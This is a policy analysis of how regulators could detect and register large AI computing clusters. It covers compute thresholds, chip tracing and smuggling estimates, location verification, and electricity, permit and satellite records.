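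- Its theoretical maximum speed for AI training exceeded 10^20 operations per second.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. That is few enough for officials to telephone every candidate. The bureau had already sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing large models. The proposal would therefore have added a general duty to file on top of written notices.

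Companies would have filed every quarter and included their plans for the next six months, so a notification due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. Quarterly filing suits clusters better than the yearly filing used for chemicals, because an operator can install thousands of chips between annual declarations.

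A company that reported once would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report. Chemical regulators could copy this rule to distinguish companies that have only stopped filing from those that have stopped the activity.

The proposal also had gaps. It covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, so a company could have argued that a cluster it already owned did not count, although the bureau's explanation suggests that the bureau meant to include existing clusters. It applied to US companies, including their foreign branches, and to individuals in the United States, so it appears not to have covered a foreign company that owned a cluster on US soil without a US subsidiary. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this second problem because each state declares the plants on its territory, whoever owns them.

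The bureau never adopted the proposal, which relied on an executive order from October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. According to 張, Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by 4 November 2026.

### Convert the threshold into chips and power

Nobody can see 10^20 operations per second from outside a building, so the regulator has to convert the threshold into things it can look for:

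chips needed = threshold ÷ speed of one chip

power needed = chips × power per chip

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip when the bureau wrote its proposal, performs about 10^15 operations per second. A cluster at the threshold would need about 100,000 of them. Each draws about 1.4 kW, including its share of server and cooling power, so the cluster would draw about 140 MW.

Newer chips change the answer. The table below uses rounded speeds from Nvidia's specifications and assumes 2 kW for each B200, a later chip.

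| Chip | Number format | Operations per second | Chips at the threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 1 × 10^15 | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| H100 | 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 50,000 | 70 MW |
| B200 | 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | 44,000 | 90 MW |
| B200 | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | 22,000 | 45 MW |

A regulator that still looked for 140 MW sites would miss a cluster of B200s that exceeded the threshold while drawing less power. It should recalculate the power figure whenever a new chip comes into wide use.

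Chips work faster with less precise numbers, but the proposal did not specify a number format. An operator with 30,000 B200s would be under the threshold at 16-bit precision and over it at 8-bit. The rule should specify one format, or use whichever gives the highest speed for training. The proposal did count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and it excluded sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and can double a chip's advertised speed.

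This kind of threshold measures what a cluster could do, so inspectors need only count the chips and check how they are connected. For most chemical thresholds, they need batch logs, because those thresholds depend on how much a plant actually made.

But 10^20 is a high threshold if the aim is to find every cluster that could train a model covered by New York's law. At full speed, a cluster at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Real training runs are less efficient, and at 40 per cent of full speed it would take about 29 days. A cluster a tenth of the size could do the same work in about ten months without having to register.

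The threshold would have to be about 8 × 10^18 operations per second to catch every cluster that could perform 10^26 operations within a year at that efficiency. That is roughly 8,000 H100s drawing 11 MW, or 3,500 B200s drawing 7 MW. The regulator would then deal with far more than 15 companies, so a short form for the smaller clusters would make sense.

### Where one cluster ends and another begins

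The Convention treats a chemical plant site as one or more plants in the same place under one operational control. Officials can usually determine the boundary by looking at the fence and asking who runs the site. It is harder to tell where a cluster ends, because its parts can be in different buildings and belong to different companies.

The European Commission's energy reporting regulation on EUR-Lex defines a data centre as a structure or group of structures. When several data centres share a facility, each operator must report separately for every data centre it runs there. This works for measuring energy use, but a cluster split between two data centres could appear as two unrelated entries.

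The US proposal instead used network speed to decide which chips belong to the same cluster. Suppose a company puts 60,000 H100s in each of two neighbouring buildings, and neither building reaches the reporting threshold alone. If a 400-gigabit link joins them, they form one cluster of 120,000 chips, which the company would have to report. With a 200-gigabit link, they would count as two separate clusters and the company would not have to report either.

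An operator could therefore avoid the duty by choosing a slower link and accepting somewhat lower performance. It could also argue that "data center networking" doesn't include a cable between two sites. If two companies each owned one of the buildings, it is unclear whether either would possess a cluster above the threshold, even with the faster link.

A safer rule would count all the chips that one company and its affiliates control at a site, regardless of how they are networked. It would also count chips at other sites or belonging to other companies if they are set up to work on the same job. The first part is easy to check and would catch most clusters. The second part depends on what operators disclose, but it gives the regulator grounds to act if the regulator later finds that they split a cluster to stay below the threshold.

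### How many data centres report in the EU

The EU's energy reporting scheme gives some idea of how many operators would comply with a cluster register. Since 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment have had to report their energy and water use each year. This much power can run about 400 H100s, so the scheme should in principle cover every cluster large enough to concern an AI regulator.

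*Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (EY and Borderstep, 2025), a study for the European Commission, found that 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres, or 35 per cent, had reported in the first round. Without Germany, the share would be 25 per cent.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
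| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Poland | 87 | 36 | 41% |
| Portugal | 87 | 4 | 5% |
| Other 18 countries | 544 | 87 | 16% |

Six countries, including Czechia and Romania, had no usable reports. Germany's lead may be partly due to its national law, which sets a lower threshold of 300 kW.

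The 35 per cent figure is not a true compliance rate, because the estimate of 2,199 includes data centres too small to owe a report, and only 608 of the 770 that reported were known to be above 500 kW. The estimate also relies partly on a voluntary directory, which may leave out sites that should have reported. These errors bias the figure in opposite directions. No country could supply a full count of its data centres.

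The Netherlands published reports for 104 data centres in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025). Estimates of the country's total range from 184 to 289, so the response rate could be between 36 and 57 per cent.

It is also unclear how well the rate applies to very large sites. Only 55 of the data centres that reported were above 10 MW, and EY and Borderstep had no count of all the data centres that size. Large operators may report more often because they have lawyers who know the rules, but Dutch data suggest that they are also more willing to file an incomplete report. In the Netherlands, the 27 per cent of facilities that withheld their energy use accounted for 48 per cent of the reported floor space, so on average they were about two and a half times as large as the others.

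### Why operators did not report

Governments caused some of the gaps. EY and Borderstep found that Germany and the Netherlands submitted their data late and that Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. Operators also had technical trouble, especially when uploading data for many sites at once. These problems should shrink with practice, and the number of Dutch reports rose by 24 in the second year.

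Other reporting problems are more lasting. More than half of the data centres that reported were colocation sites, where customers install their own servers in the operator's building. The operator provides space, power and cooling, but may not know what the servers do, and its contracts may forbid it to pass on customers' data. The rules still require it to collect figures on computing capacity and data traffic from those customers. Uptime Institute (2025), which advises the data-centre industry, says this requirement "has proved to be unworkable".

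Operators' concerns about confidentiality also "compromised" the second round of reporting, according to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). Operators had little to fear from not reporting, since the Green Web Foundation knew of no consequences for it, according to its *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe*.

Even a complete EU register would be of little help in identifying AI clusters, because it has no field for the number of AI chips. EY and Borderstep suggest that the register's measure of server capacity may be too vague to capture the performance of servers built around these chips.

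Regulators also need to check the figures that operators file. The average data centre reported 17 MW of installed computing equipment, but that equipment used only enough electricity to run at that level for about 900 hours a year. The median was only 1.3 MW, so a few entries with the wrong units probably inflated the average. These errors would appear at the top of a regulator's list of very large sites, but the regulator could remove most of them by comparing each site's stated power with its yearly electricity use.

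### Who should file

Three companies may each know part of what the regulator needs to know. Suppose a property company owns a building, a cloud company installs 110,000 H100s in it, and an AI developer rents them all for a year. The property company knows how much power its tenant uses, the cloud company knows how many chips there are and how they are connected, and the developer knows what it is training.

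The cloud company should have to register the cluster, because it controls the chips and can count them. Making the property company responsible would repeat the EU's mistake of asking landlords for facts that only their tenants have. If the developer were responsible, the duty would pass to a new company with each rental contract, and nobody would have to register a cluster that had no renter or served many small customers.

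The cloud company's landlord and the AI developer using the cluster should still have to report what they know. Landlords could give the name and contracted power of any tenant using more than, say, 5 MW, which they can read off the lease. Developers that already register in New York could add the location of each cluster they train on and the name of the company that runs it. The law should override any confidentiality clause that forbids this, and protect the reported information as strictly as chemical companies' trade secrets. If the cloud company then fails to register, the regulator can learn its name from either its landlord or its customer.

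## Trace AI clusters through chip sales, imports and hosting companies

A regulator can also find unregistered clusters by tracing chips from the companies that sold them, much as a chemical authority asks suppliers for their customers' names. Chip designers often don't sell to the final user, so this takes several steps. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on the way.

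### Follow the chips to their operator

1. Ask each chip designer whom it sold to, how many chips of each model, and their serial numbers.
2. Ask the server builders among those buyers which chips they put in which servers, and who bought the servers.
3. Ask distributors and resellers the same question, until the buyer is a company that runs the servers.
4. Check customs entries for imports that no seller reported.
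5. Ask the hosting company at the delivery address which tenant owns the servers and how much power it has contracted.
6. Ask that tenant how many chips it runs and how they are connected, and compare the answer with the register.

The table shows what each company or agency knows and how a regulator could get the information.

| Record holder | What its records show | Legal route |
|---|---|---|
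| Chip designer | First buyer, model, quantity, serial numbers | Written notice; record-keeping rules for exports |
| Server builder | Chips in each server, next buyer | Written notice; help from another government if the builder is abroad |
| Distributor or reseller | Delivery address, next buyer | Written notice, or a duty to report resales |
| Customs service | Importer, value, sending country | A right to other agencies' data; import permits |
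| Hosting company | Tenant, contracted power | Written notice, or a duty on landlords to report |
| Operator | Number of chips, network, customers | The registration law |

US law covers only part of this chain. The Export Administration Regulations make exporters keep records for five years and show them to the Bureau of Industry and Security on request, but they don't cover a sale between two American companies for use in the United States. The bureau based its 2024 survey of AI developers on the Defense Production Act, whose main powers lapse unless Congress renews them. A law that creates a cluster register should therefore include its own power to send notices to anyone in the chain.

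Customs entries are harder to use for chips than for chemicals that have their own codes, because the codes for processors and computers do not separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs (World Trade Atlas). A regulator could narrow the search by selecting entries with a high value per unit. In October 2026 Malaysian customs seized 30 AI servers worth $12.1 million, or about $400,000 each (Popular AI, 2026, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*), and few other computers cost that much.

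The Malaysian case also shows how permits can be useful. Officials stopped the servers because the shipment lacked authorisation to travel on to another country. They did not name the chips' maker or the destination, so the seizure is not evidence of smuggling to China.

### Advantages over chemicals

Very few companies make AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A regulator can contact those five directly and spend most of its effort on the other owners.

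The chips are also expensive. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, 8,000 chips would cost about $240 million. A company that spends that much usually has lenders, insurers and auditors, who also keep records.

Finally, unlike the chemicals a plant uses up, a chip sold in 2024 still exists unless somebody has scrapped it. Inspectors can use its serial number to match it to a sale years later.

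### Where the trail breaks

The chip designer's sales records show only the first buyer, so each resale makes them less useful. For rented chips, the records identify the cloud company, which may not be the one training a model on them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies bought chips equal to about 20 million H100s between 2022 and 2025, and that about 9 million of these are available to rent.

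A developer can also rent a cluster abroad. The developer's home country then has no import record, so its regulator has to rely on the developer's reports or on the host country's regulator.

Chips sold before registration became compulsory are easy to overlook. The regulator should ask soon for sales records going back to 2022, when Nvidia introduced the H100, because exporters need to keep records for only five years.

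Some sold chips are not in any cluster. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. A regulator that assumed every sold chip was running would look for several very large clusters that did not exist.

### Records of hosting and cloud companies

A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives cloud companies a reason to record how much computing power each customer uses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data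 centres that already provide this much to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

The rule measures computing power in units of total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 comes to about 16,000 units whether it uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because it processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast. A cluster register could copy this measure instead of specifying a number format.

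The limit is 12 million units, or about 750 H100s. It applies to the combined total across data centres whose networks let them work as one, so an operator can't avoid it just by splitting the chips between two buildings.

The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Buyers with US headquarters can qualify for an exemption, but the exporter must report those sales. The bureau should therefore soon have a much better list of who owns chips in these countries. Regulators there could ask the bureau for this information, much as chemical authorities ask each other about mismatched shipments.

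### How many chips go astray

The research group Epoch AI gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

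Epoch reached this figure by combining two calculations:

- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Indictments and news reports allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted these cases for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled them up for smuggling that nobody detected. The median was 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold in a year, and added a share for buyers who do not use sellers. The median was 700,000.

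The share of smuggling that is discovered is the weakest input to Epoch's estimate. Epoch assumed a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true share is 10 per cent, the same cases imply eight times as much smuggling as they would at 80 per cent.

Epoch compares its result with two earlier estimates, one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and one from the newsletter ChinaTalk.

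| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The overlap between the ranges is weaker support than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch took parts of its sales model from CNAS. An error in the CNAS assumptions could therefore affect all three estimates.

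Trade statistics provide separate evidence. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. As with discrepancies in chemical transfers, the gap could have an innocent cause. China may have recorded the country where the servers were made, not the country that shipped them.

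Records of individual shipments show much less. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips named in the documents, so a regulator with access to full customs and sales records should find far more.

A loss of around 3 per cent would barely affect the chip count in most countries, but the loss is probably concentrated in the countries that smugglers ship through. A regulator there might spend months looking for an unregistered cluster when the chips have already left the country. In China, the smuggled chips would be enough for six clusters of 100,000 H100s each, and official import figures might show none of those chips.

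### Recent cases

In the largest prosecution, the US Justice Department charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server builder, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The employees allegedly sold the servers to a company that passed them on to China. According to Epoch, the indictment alleges that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. It also alleges that the intermediary had no capacity to store or use so many servers. A cluster regulator could run the same check by comparing each large buyer's purchases with the power available at its sites.

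The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is closer to what a cluster regulator would face. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. These may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch's model includes the possibility that none were diverted.

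The case also shows why a regulator should question server builders as well as chip designers. According to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement of the smuggling. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion.

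The testimony does not show how large the problem is. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire calls the answers "evasive and noncommittal". Huang said he did not know at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he was not accountable for whom his customers sold to. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that Nvidia had developed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

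If Nvidia really does not know where its customers' chips go, its sales records can only give a regulator a starting point. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said he would demand that the company preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A cluster regulator should make the same demand before it starts asking questions, so that sellers do not delete old sales data.

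### A chip registry

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and intended site, and update the entry whenever someone sold or moved the chip. The regulator could then search for sites with thousands of chips, instead of following each sale from company to company.

CNAS (2025) argued that the Bureau of Industry and Security could use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. The licences and reports under the November 2026 rule will supply some of this information, but only for certain countries and buyers.

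However, a second-hand seller may not report the sale. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, even after several changes of owner. That body could be the bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Someone would still have to tell it about legitimate moves, or it would waste time on false alarms.

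### Chips that report their location

CSET compared several ways to check a chip's location and favoured a system that sends signals to the chip, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

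maximum distance = delay × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after a request means that the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A slow reply proves little, because the cause may be distance or a busy network.

This can show that a chip has probably left Malaysia but is much less useful for finding clusters. Even a delay of one millisecond leaves a radius of 100 km, which could contain dozens of data centres. The method also reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. A cluster regulator would still need the registry or an inspection to learn which building the chips are in.

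The cost looks manageable. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million per year in total. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signals did in any of them.

In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks, but it was not law as of 5 December 2026. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The bill text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) would allow periodic inspections as an alternative to signals. In November, the act was one of three chip bills that Congress might add to the annual defence bill.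 Tim Scott endorsed a set of chip measures for that bill on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

The bill covers chips that are sent to foreign countries or transferred within them. It would help regulators in Malaysia or Singapore if the United States shared the data, but it would not help find an unregistered cluster in Texas.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this or put it in writing. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s, which is better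 evidence that it can work.

Nvidia also argues against building "kill switches" and backdoors into chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill forbids them. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a kill switch, which does not forbid one. Still, measuring a delay does not require a way to turn off a chip or read its data.

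The more serious objection is that foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips might choose a Chinese supplier such as Huawei. For now they have little choice. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That argument will weaken if Huawei catches up.

### A worked example of a chip balance

The figures in this example are invented. A country requires operators to register any cluster with the computing power of 8,000 H100s or more. Its regulator adds up the chips in sellers' records since 2022 and subtracts every chip it can account for.

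| Item | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Sold into the country | 400,000 |
| Recorded re-exports | −30,000 |
| Scrapped or returned | −10,000 |
| In storage or not yet installed | −15,000 |
| In registered clusters | −270,000 |
| In small installations, such as universities and company server rooms | −50,000 |
| Remainder to explain | 25,000 |

The remaining chips are enough for three unregistered clusters, but there may be none if the chips are scattered. The number of chips in small installations is a survey estimate and could be anywhere from 40,000 to 60,000, so the remainder could be between 15,000 and 35,000. An error in the sales figure could have a larger effect. If sellers overstated sales by 5 per cent, for example by counting cancelled orders, the remainder would include 20,000 chips that were never sold.

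The regulator therefore looks at who bought the remainder. One hosting company received 14,000 H100-equivalents and registered nothing. A reseller that has since closed received 6,000. The other 5,000 went to 40 buyers that each bought at most 300, so the survey probably missed some small installations.

The hosting company names the tenant that owns the servers. The tenant runs all 14,000 chips in one cluster and did not know about the register. The reseller's 6,000 chips are below the threshold, but whoever bought them may have added them to others, so the regulator asks the reseller's former bank and shipping company where the chips went.

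As with chemical imports, totals can match even when some filers are missing. Suppose a registered operator had bought 25,000 H100-equivalents second-hand from abroad. These chips would appear in the register but not in the sellers' records, so they would offset the 25,000 missing from the register. The regulator can catch this only by matching serial numbers, so it should ask sellers and operators for those as well as totals.

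## Find AI clusters through electricity records, permits and satellite images

An operator that buys second-hand chips through resellers may leave no clear sales record, but its cluster still needs a building, electricity and cooling, which are hard to hide. A cluster at the threshold in the US proposal would draw 45 to 140 MW, depending on its chips. The smallest cluster that could train a model covered by New York's law within a year would draw 7 to 11 MW.

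The table lists the signs a regulator can look for and who holds the record of each. The sizes and costs are rough, and the entries for water, fibre and infrared images are the least certain.

| Sign | Record holder | Size of site it can reveal | When it appears | Cost of searching | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection request | Utility or grid operator | Several MW or more | A year or more before opening | Low, with a right to the data | Projects that nobody builds; smelters; factories |
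| Metered load | Electricity supplier | About 1 MW or more | A month or two after start-up | Low, with a right to the data | Smelters, factories, cryptocurrency mines |
| Building permit | Local government | Any new building; some conversions | Before construction | Moderate, because records are scattered | Warehouses, ordinary data centres |
| Air permit | Environmental agency | Sites with several large generators or turbines | Usually before installation | Moderate | Hospitals, factories, ordinary data centres |
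| Cooling water | Water utility | Large sites that cool by evaporation | Before opening, or months later in bills | Moderate | Food plants, power stations |
| Fibre link | Telecoms company | No clear minimum | Months before opening | High, because private firms hold the records | Ordinary data centres, telephone exchanges |
| Tax incentive | State or local government | Depends on the scheme's minimum investment | Before or during construction | Low | Ordinary data centres, cancelled projects |
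| Visible satellite image | Image supplier | About 100 MW; less if the address is known | Days or weeks after a change on the ground | Coarse images are free, detailed ones are not | Warehouses, ordinary data centres, cryptocurrency mines |
| Infrared satellite image | Image supplier | Large sites in operation | After start-up | Coarse images are free, detailed ones are not | Factories, power stations, sunlit roofs |

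A regulator with a right to other agencies' data should start with electricity records, because they cover existing sites as well as new ones. It can then check each candidate site against permits and satellite images.

### Grid requests and metered load

The developer of a large site has to ask for a grid connection long before the site opens. The request normally gives a name, a location and the power needed. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from construction to operation at just over a year to about 3.6 years, so the regulator could write to the developer before any chips arrive.

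Some US grid operators want to compile lists of large customers. In July 2026 PJM, whose grid serves 13 states, proposed a registry of large power users whose supply it could cut during shortages (Aton 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). Federal energy regulators have since approved a rule requiring utilities to list customers that use 50 MW or more, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign reports. That cut-off would be slightly too high for a cluster regulator, because a cluster of 22,000 B200s could cross the threshold in the US proposal at 45 MW and stay off the list.

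Requests for electricity also include many projects that nobody will build. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that US states and utilities are adopting special tariffs and other measures to weed out speculative data centres. The Texas grid operator at one point had requests for 41 GW of new cryptocurrency mines but had approved planning studies for only 9 GW. A request is therefore a reason to watch a site but doesn't show that a cluster exists there.

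Meter readings show how much electricity a site actually uses. Utilities already collect them for billing, so a search costs little once the law allows it. The regulator should ask for every customer above a set load. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts the average consumption of large AI sites at 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, so a 45 MW cluster might average only 27 MW, and a 7 MW cluster about 4 MW. The regulator should therefore set the load at the lower average figure, rather than at the capacity of a cluster at its threshold, or ask for peak demand.

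The utility usually knows what business each large customer is in, so officials can quickly remove smelters and steelworks from the list. They should check that the utility's description of each customer is current. Two large cryptocurrency mines in Rockdale, Texas, which may each need up to 500 MW, are on the site of a former aluminium smelter.

Cryptocurrency mines are harder to tell apart from AI clusters because both run racks of computers day and night. Miners often cut their consumption when power becomes expensive, whereas AI operators have less reason to leave costly chips idle. A drop in consumption when prices rise therefore suggests a mine but doesn't prove it, since grid operators such as PJM may also force AI sites to cut back.

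Customers can falsify meter readings too. In November 2026 a Russian utility found 150 units of mining equipment in a hangar near Krasnoyarsk, where someone had tampered with the meter. The farm had used about 5,000 MWh over roughly half a year, according to Вести.ru's *Ущерб от работы нелегальной криптофермы под Красноярском превысил 18 млн рублей*, or about 1.1 MW on average. To detect tampering, a utility can meter the transformer that supplies several customers:

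unexplained load = load through the transformer − customers' metered load − normal losses

Malaysia's national utility has tried such meters in a pilot project. It also keeps a database of suspected premises and their owners or tenants to guide inspections, as Eng explains in *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*. The utility found 13,827 premises that had illegally used electricity for crypto mining between 2020 and August 2025. Those cases involved stolen power, so an AI operator that pays its bills would not show up in the same way. But an operator could not hide a cluster of 7 MW or more from the utility for long by tampering with a meter.

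### Permits and other local records

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that data centres normally need air permits because their backup generators burn diesel. A permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. For example, a site with 20 generators of 3 MW each has 60 MW of backup power. Operators often install enough to run the whole site at its peak, so total generator capacity is a reasonable first estimate of the site's size. But some install much less, especially at the largest AI sites, so a regulator that relied on generator capacity alone would underestimate some of the clusters it most wants to find.

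Permit applications can also include blueprints, the number of buildings planned and the owner's name. In the United States, many local governments publish these applications in online databases. Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists several registers, including the Environmental Protection Agency's facility registry and California's records of air permits and backup generators. Other countries may publish much less, so the regulator may have to ask each local authority for its records.

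After getting a permit, the operator may add buildings, cancel planned ones or build more slowly than expected. Permits are therefore best for finding a site and its owner, and the regulator needs meter readings or images to find out what the owner built.

A cluster in a converted building, such as a factory, is easier to miss than one in a new building, because the operator may not need a new building permit or have to clear land. The operator would probably still need more electricity and new cooling equipment, so the utility should see the change first.

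Water, fibre and tax records are less useful for finding clusters. A site that cools by evaporation needs a large water supply, but one that cools with air needs little, so water records could miss it. Every data centre needs a fibre link, so having one doesn't distinguish an AI cluster, and telecoms companies may treat their records as confidential. Tax records are more useful when they exist. Epoch used a tax abatement agreement to learn about a data centre that the developer Crusoe is building at Goodnight, Texas. However, an operator that wants to stay hidden can avoid creating such a record by not claiming the tax break.

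### Sites with their own power plants

An operator that generates its own electricity may buy little or nothing from the utility, so a search of the utility's customers would miss it. A cryptocurrency mine in Pennsylvania, for example, takes its power directly from the nuclear plant next door.

The power plant itself leaves other records. Gas turbines need an air permit, whether they supply main or backup power, and are visible from above. The regulator can also ask gas suppliers to name their large customers. Solar panels and batteries need no air permit, but running a 45 MW cluster on them around the clock would take several square kilometres of panels, which are easy to see.

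An existing power plant's generation reports can help a regulator find a cluster that the plant supplies directly. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), examined five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania where cryptocurrency miners had moved in. The plants' combined output rose sharply from 2021, and they used a growing share of it on site. A regulator could look for the same pattern at other plants, although EIA already knew from press articles and company reports that these five had miners.

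Permit records won't reveal a site if its operator never applied for a permit. *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use* reports that in 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued the AI company xAI, alleging that it ran gas turbines at a Mississippi data centre without a permit. Satellite images would still show such turbines, so the regulator should compare images with permits as well as using each to find sites.

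### What satellite images show

A modern AI data centre can look like a warehouse from above until the operator installs its equipment. Epoch looks for a combination of three features:

- **Cooling equipment:** rectangular units with fans, on the roof or around the building.
- **Backup generators:** a row of rectangular units beside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
- **A substation:** in the United States, usually a grey slab with electrical equipment and cables on top. In China it is often inside a building.

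Warehouses don't need most of these features, but ordinary data centres can have all three. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) compiled details of 403 very large US data centres that operated between May 2024 and April 2025, with an average capacity of 40 MW. A regulator looking for large data centres would find all of these and then have to work out which ones held an AI cluster. Cryptocurrency mines also have cooling and a substation, but they have less need for backup generators because they can tolerate power interruptions.

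It makes sense to search first with free satellite images and pay for detailed ones only of likely sites. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images that are detailed enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Analysts need images with pixels of 30 cm or less to count the fans on a cooling unit, and they usually have to buy them.

After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked through satellite images of the area and noticed freshly cleared land. They zoomed in, found buildings that might be data centres, and confirmed the match by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. A regulator looking for an unknown operator would not know which county to search or what the operator's buildings look like, but it could start with utilities' lists of new substations.

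Some data centres are hard to recognise even in detailed images. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

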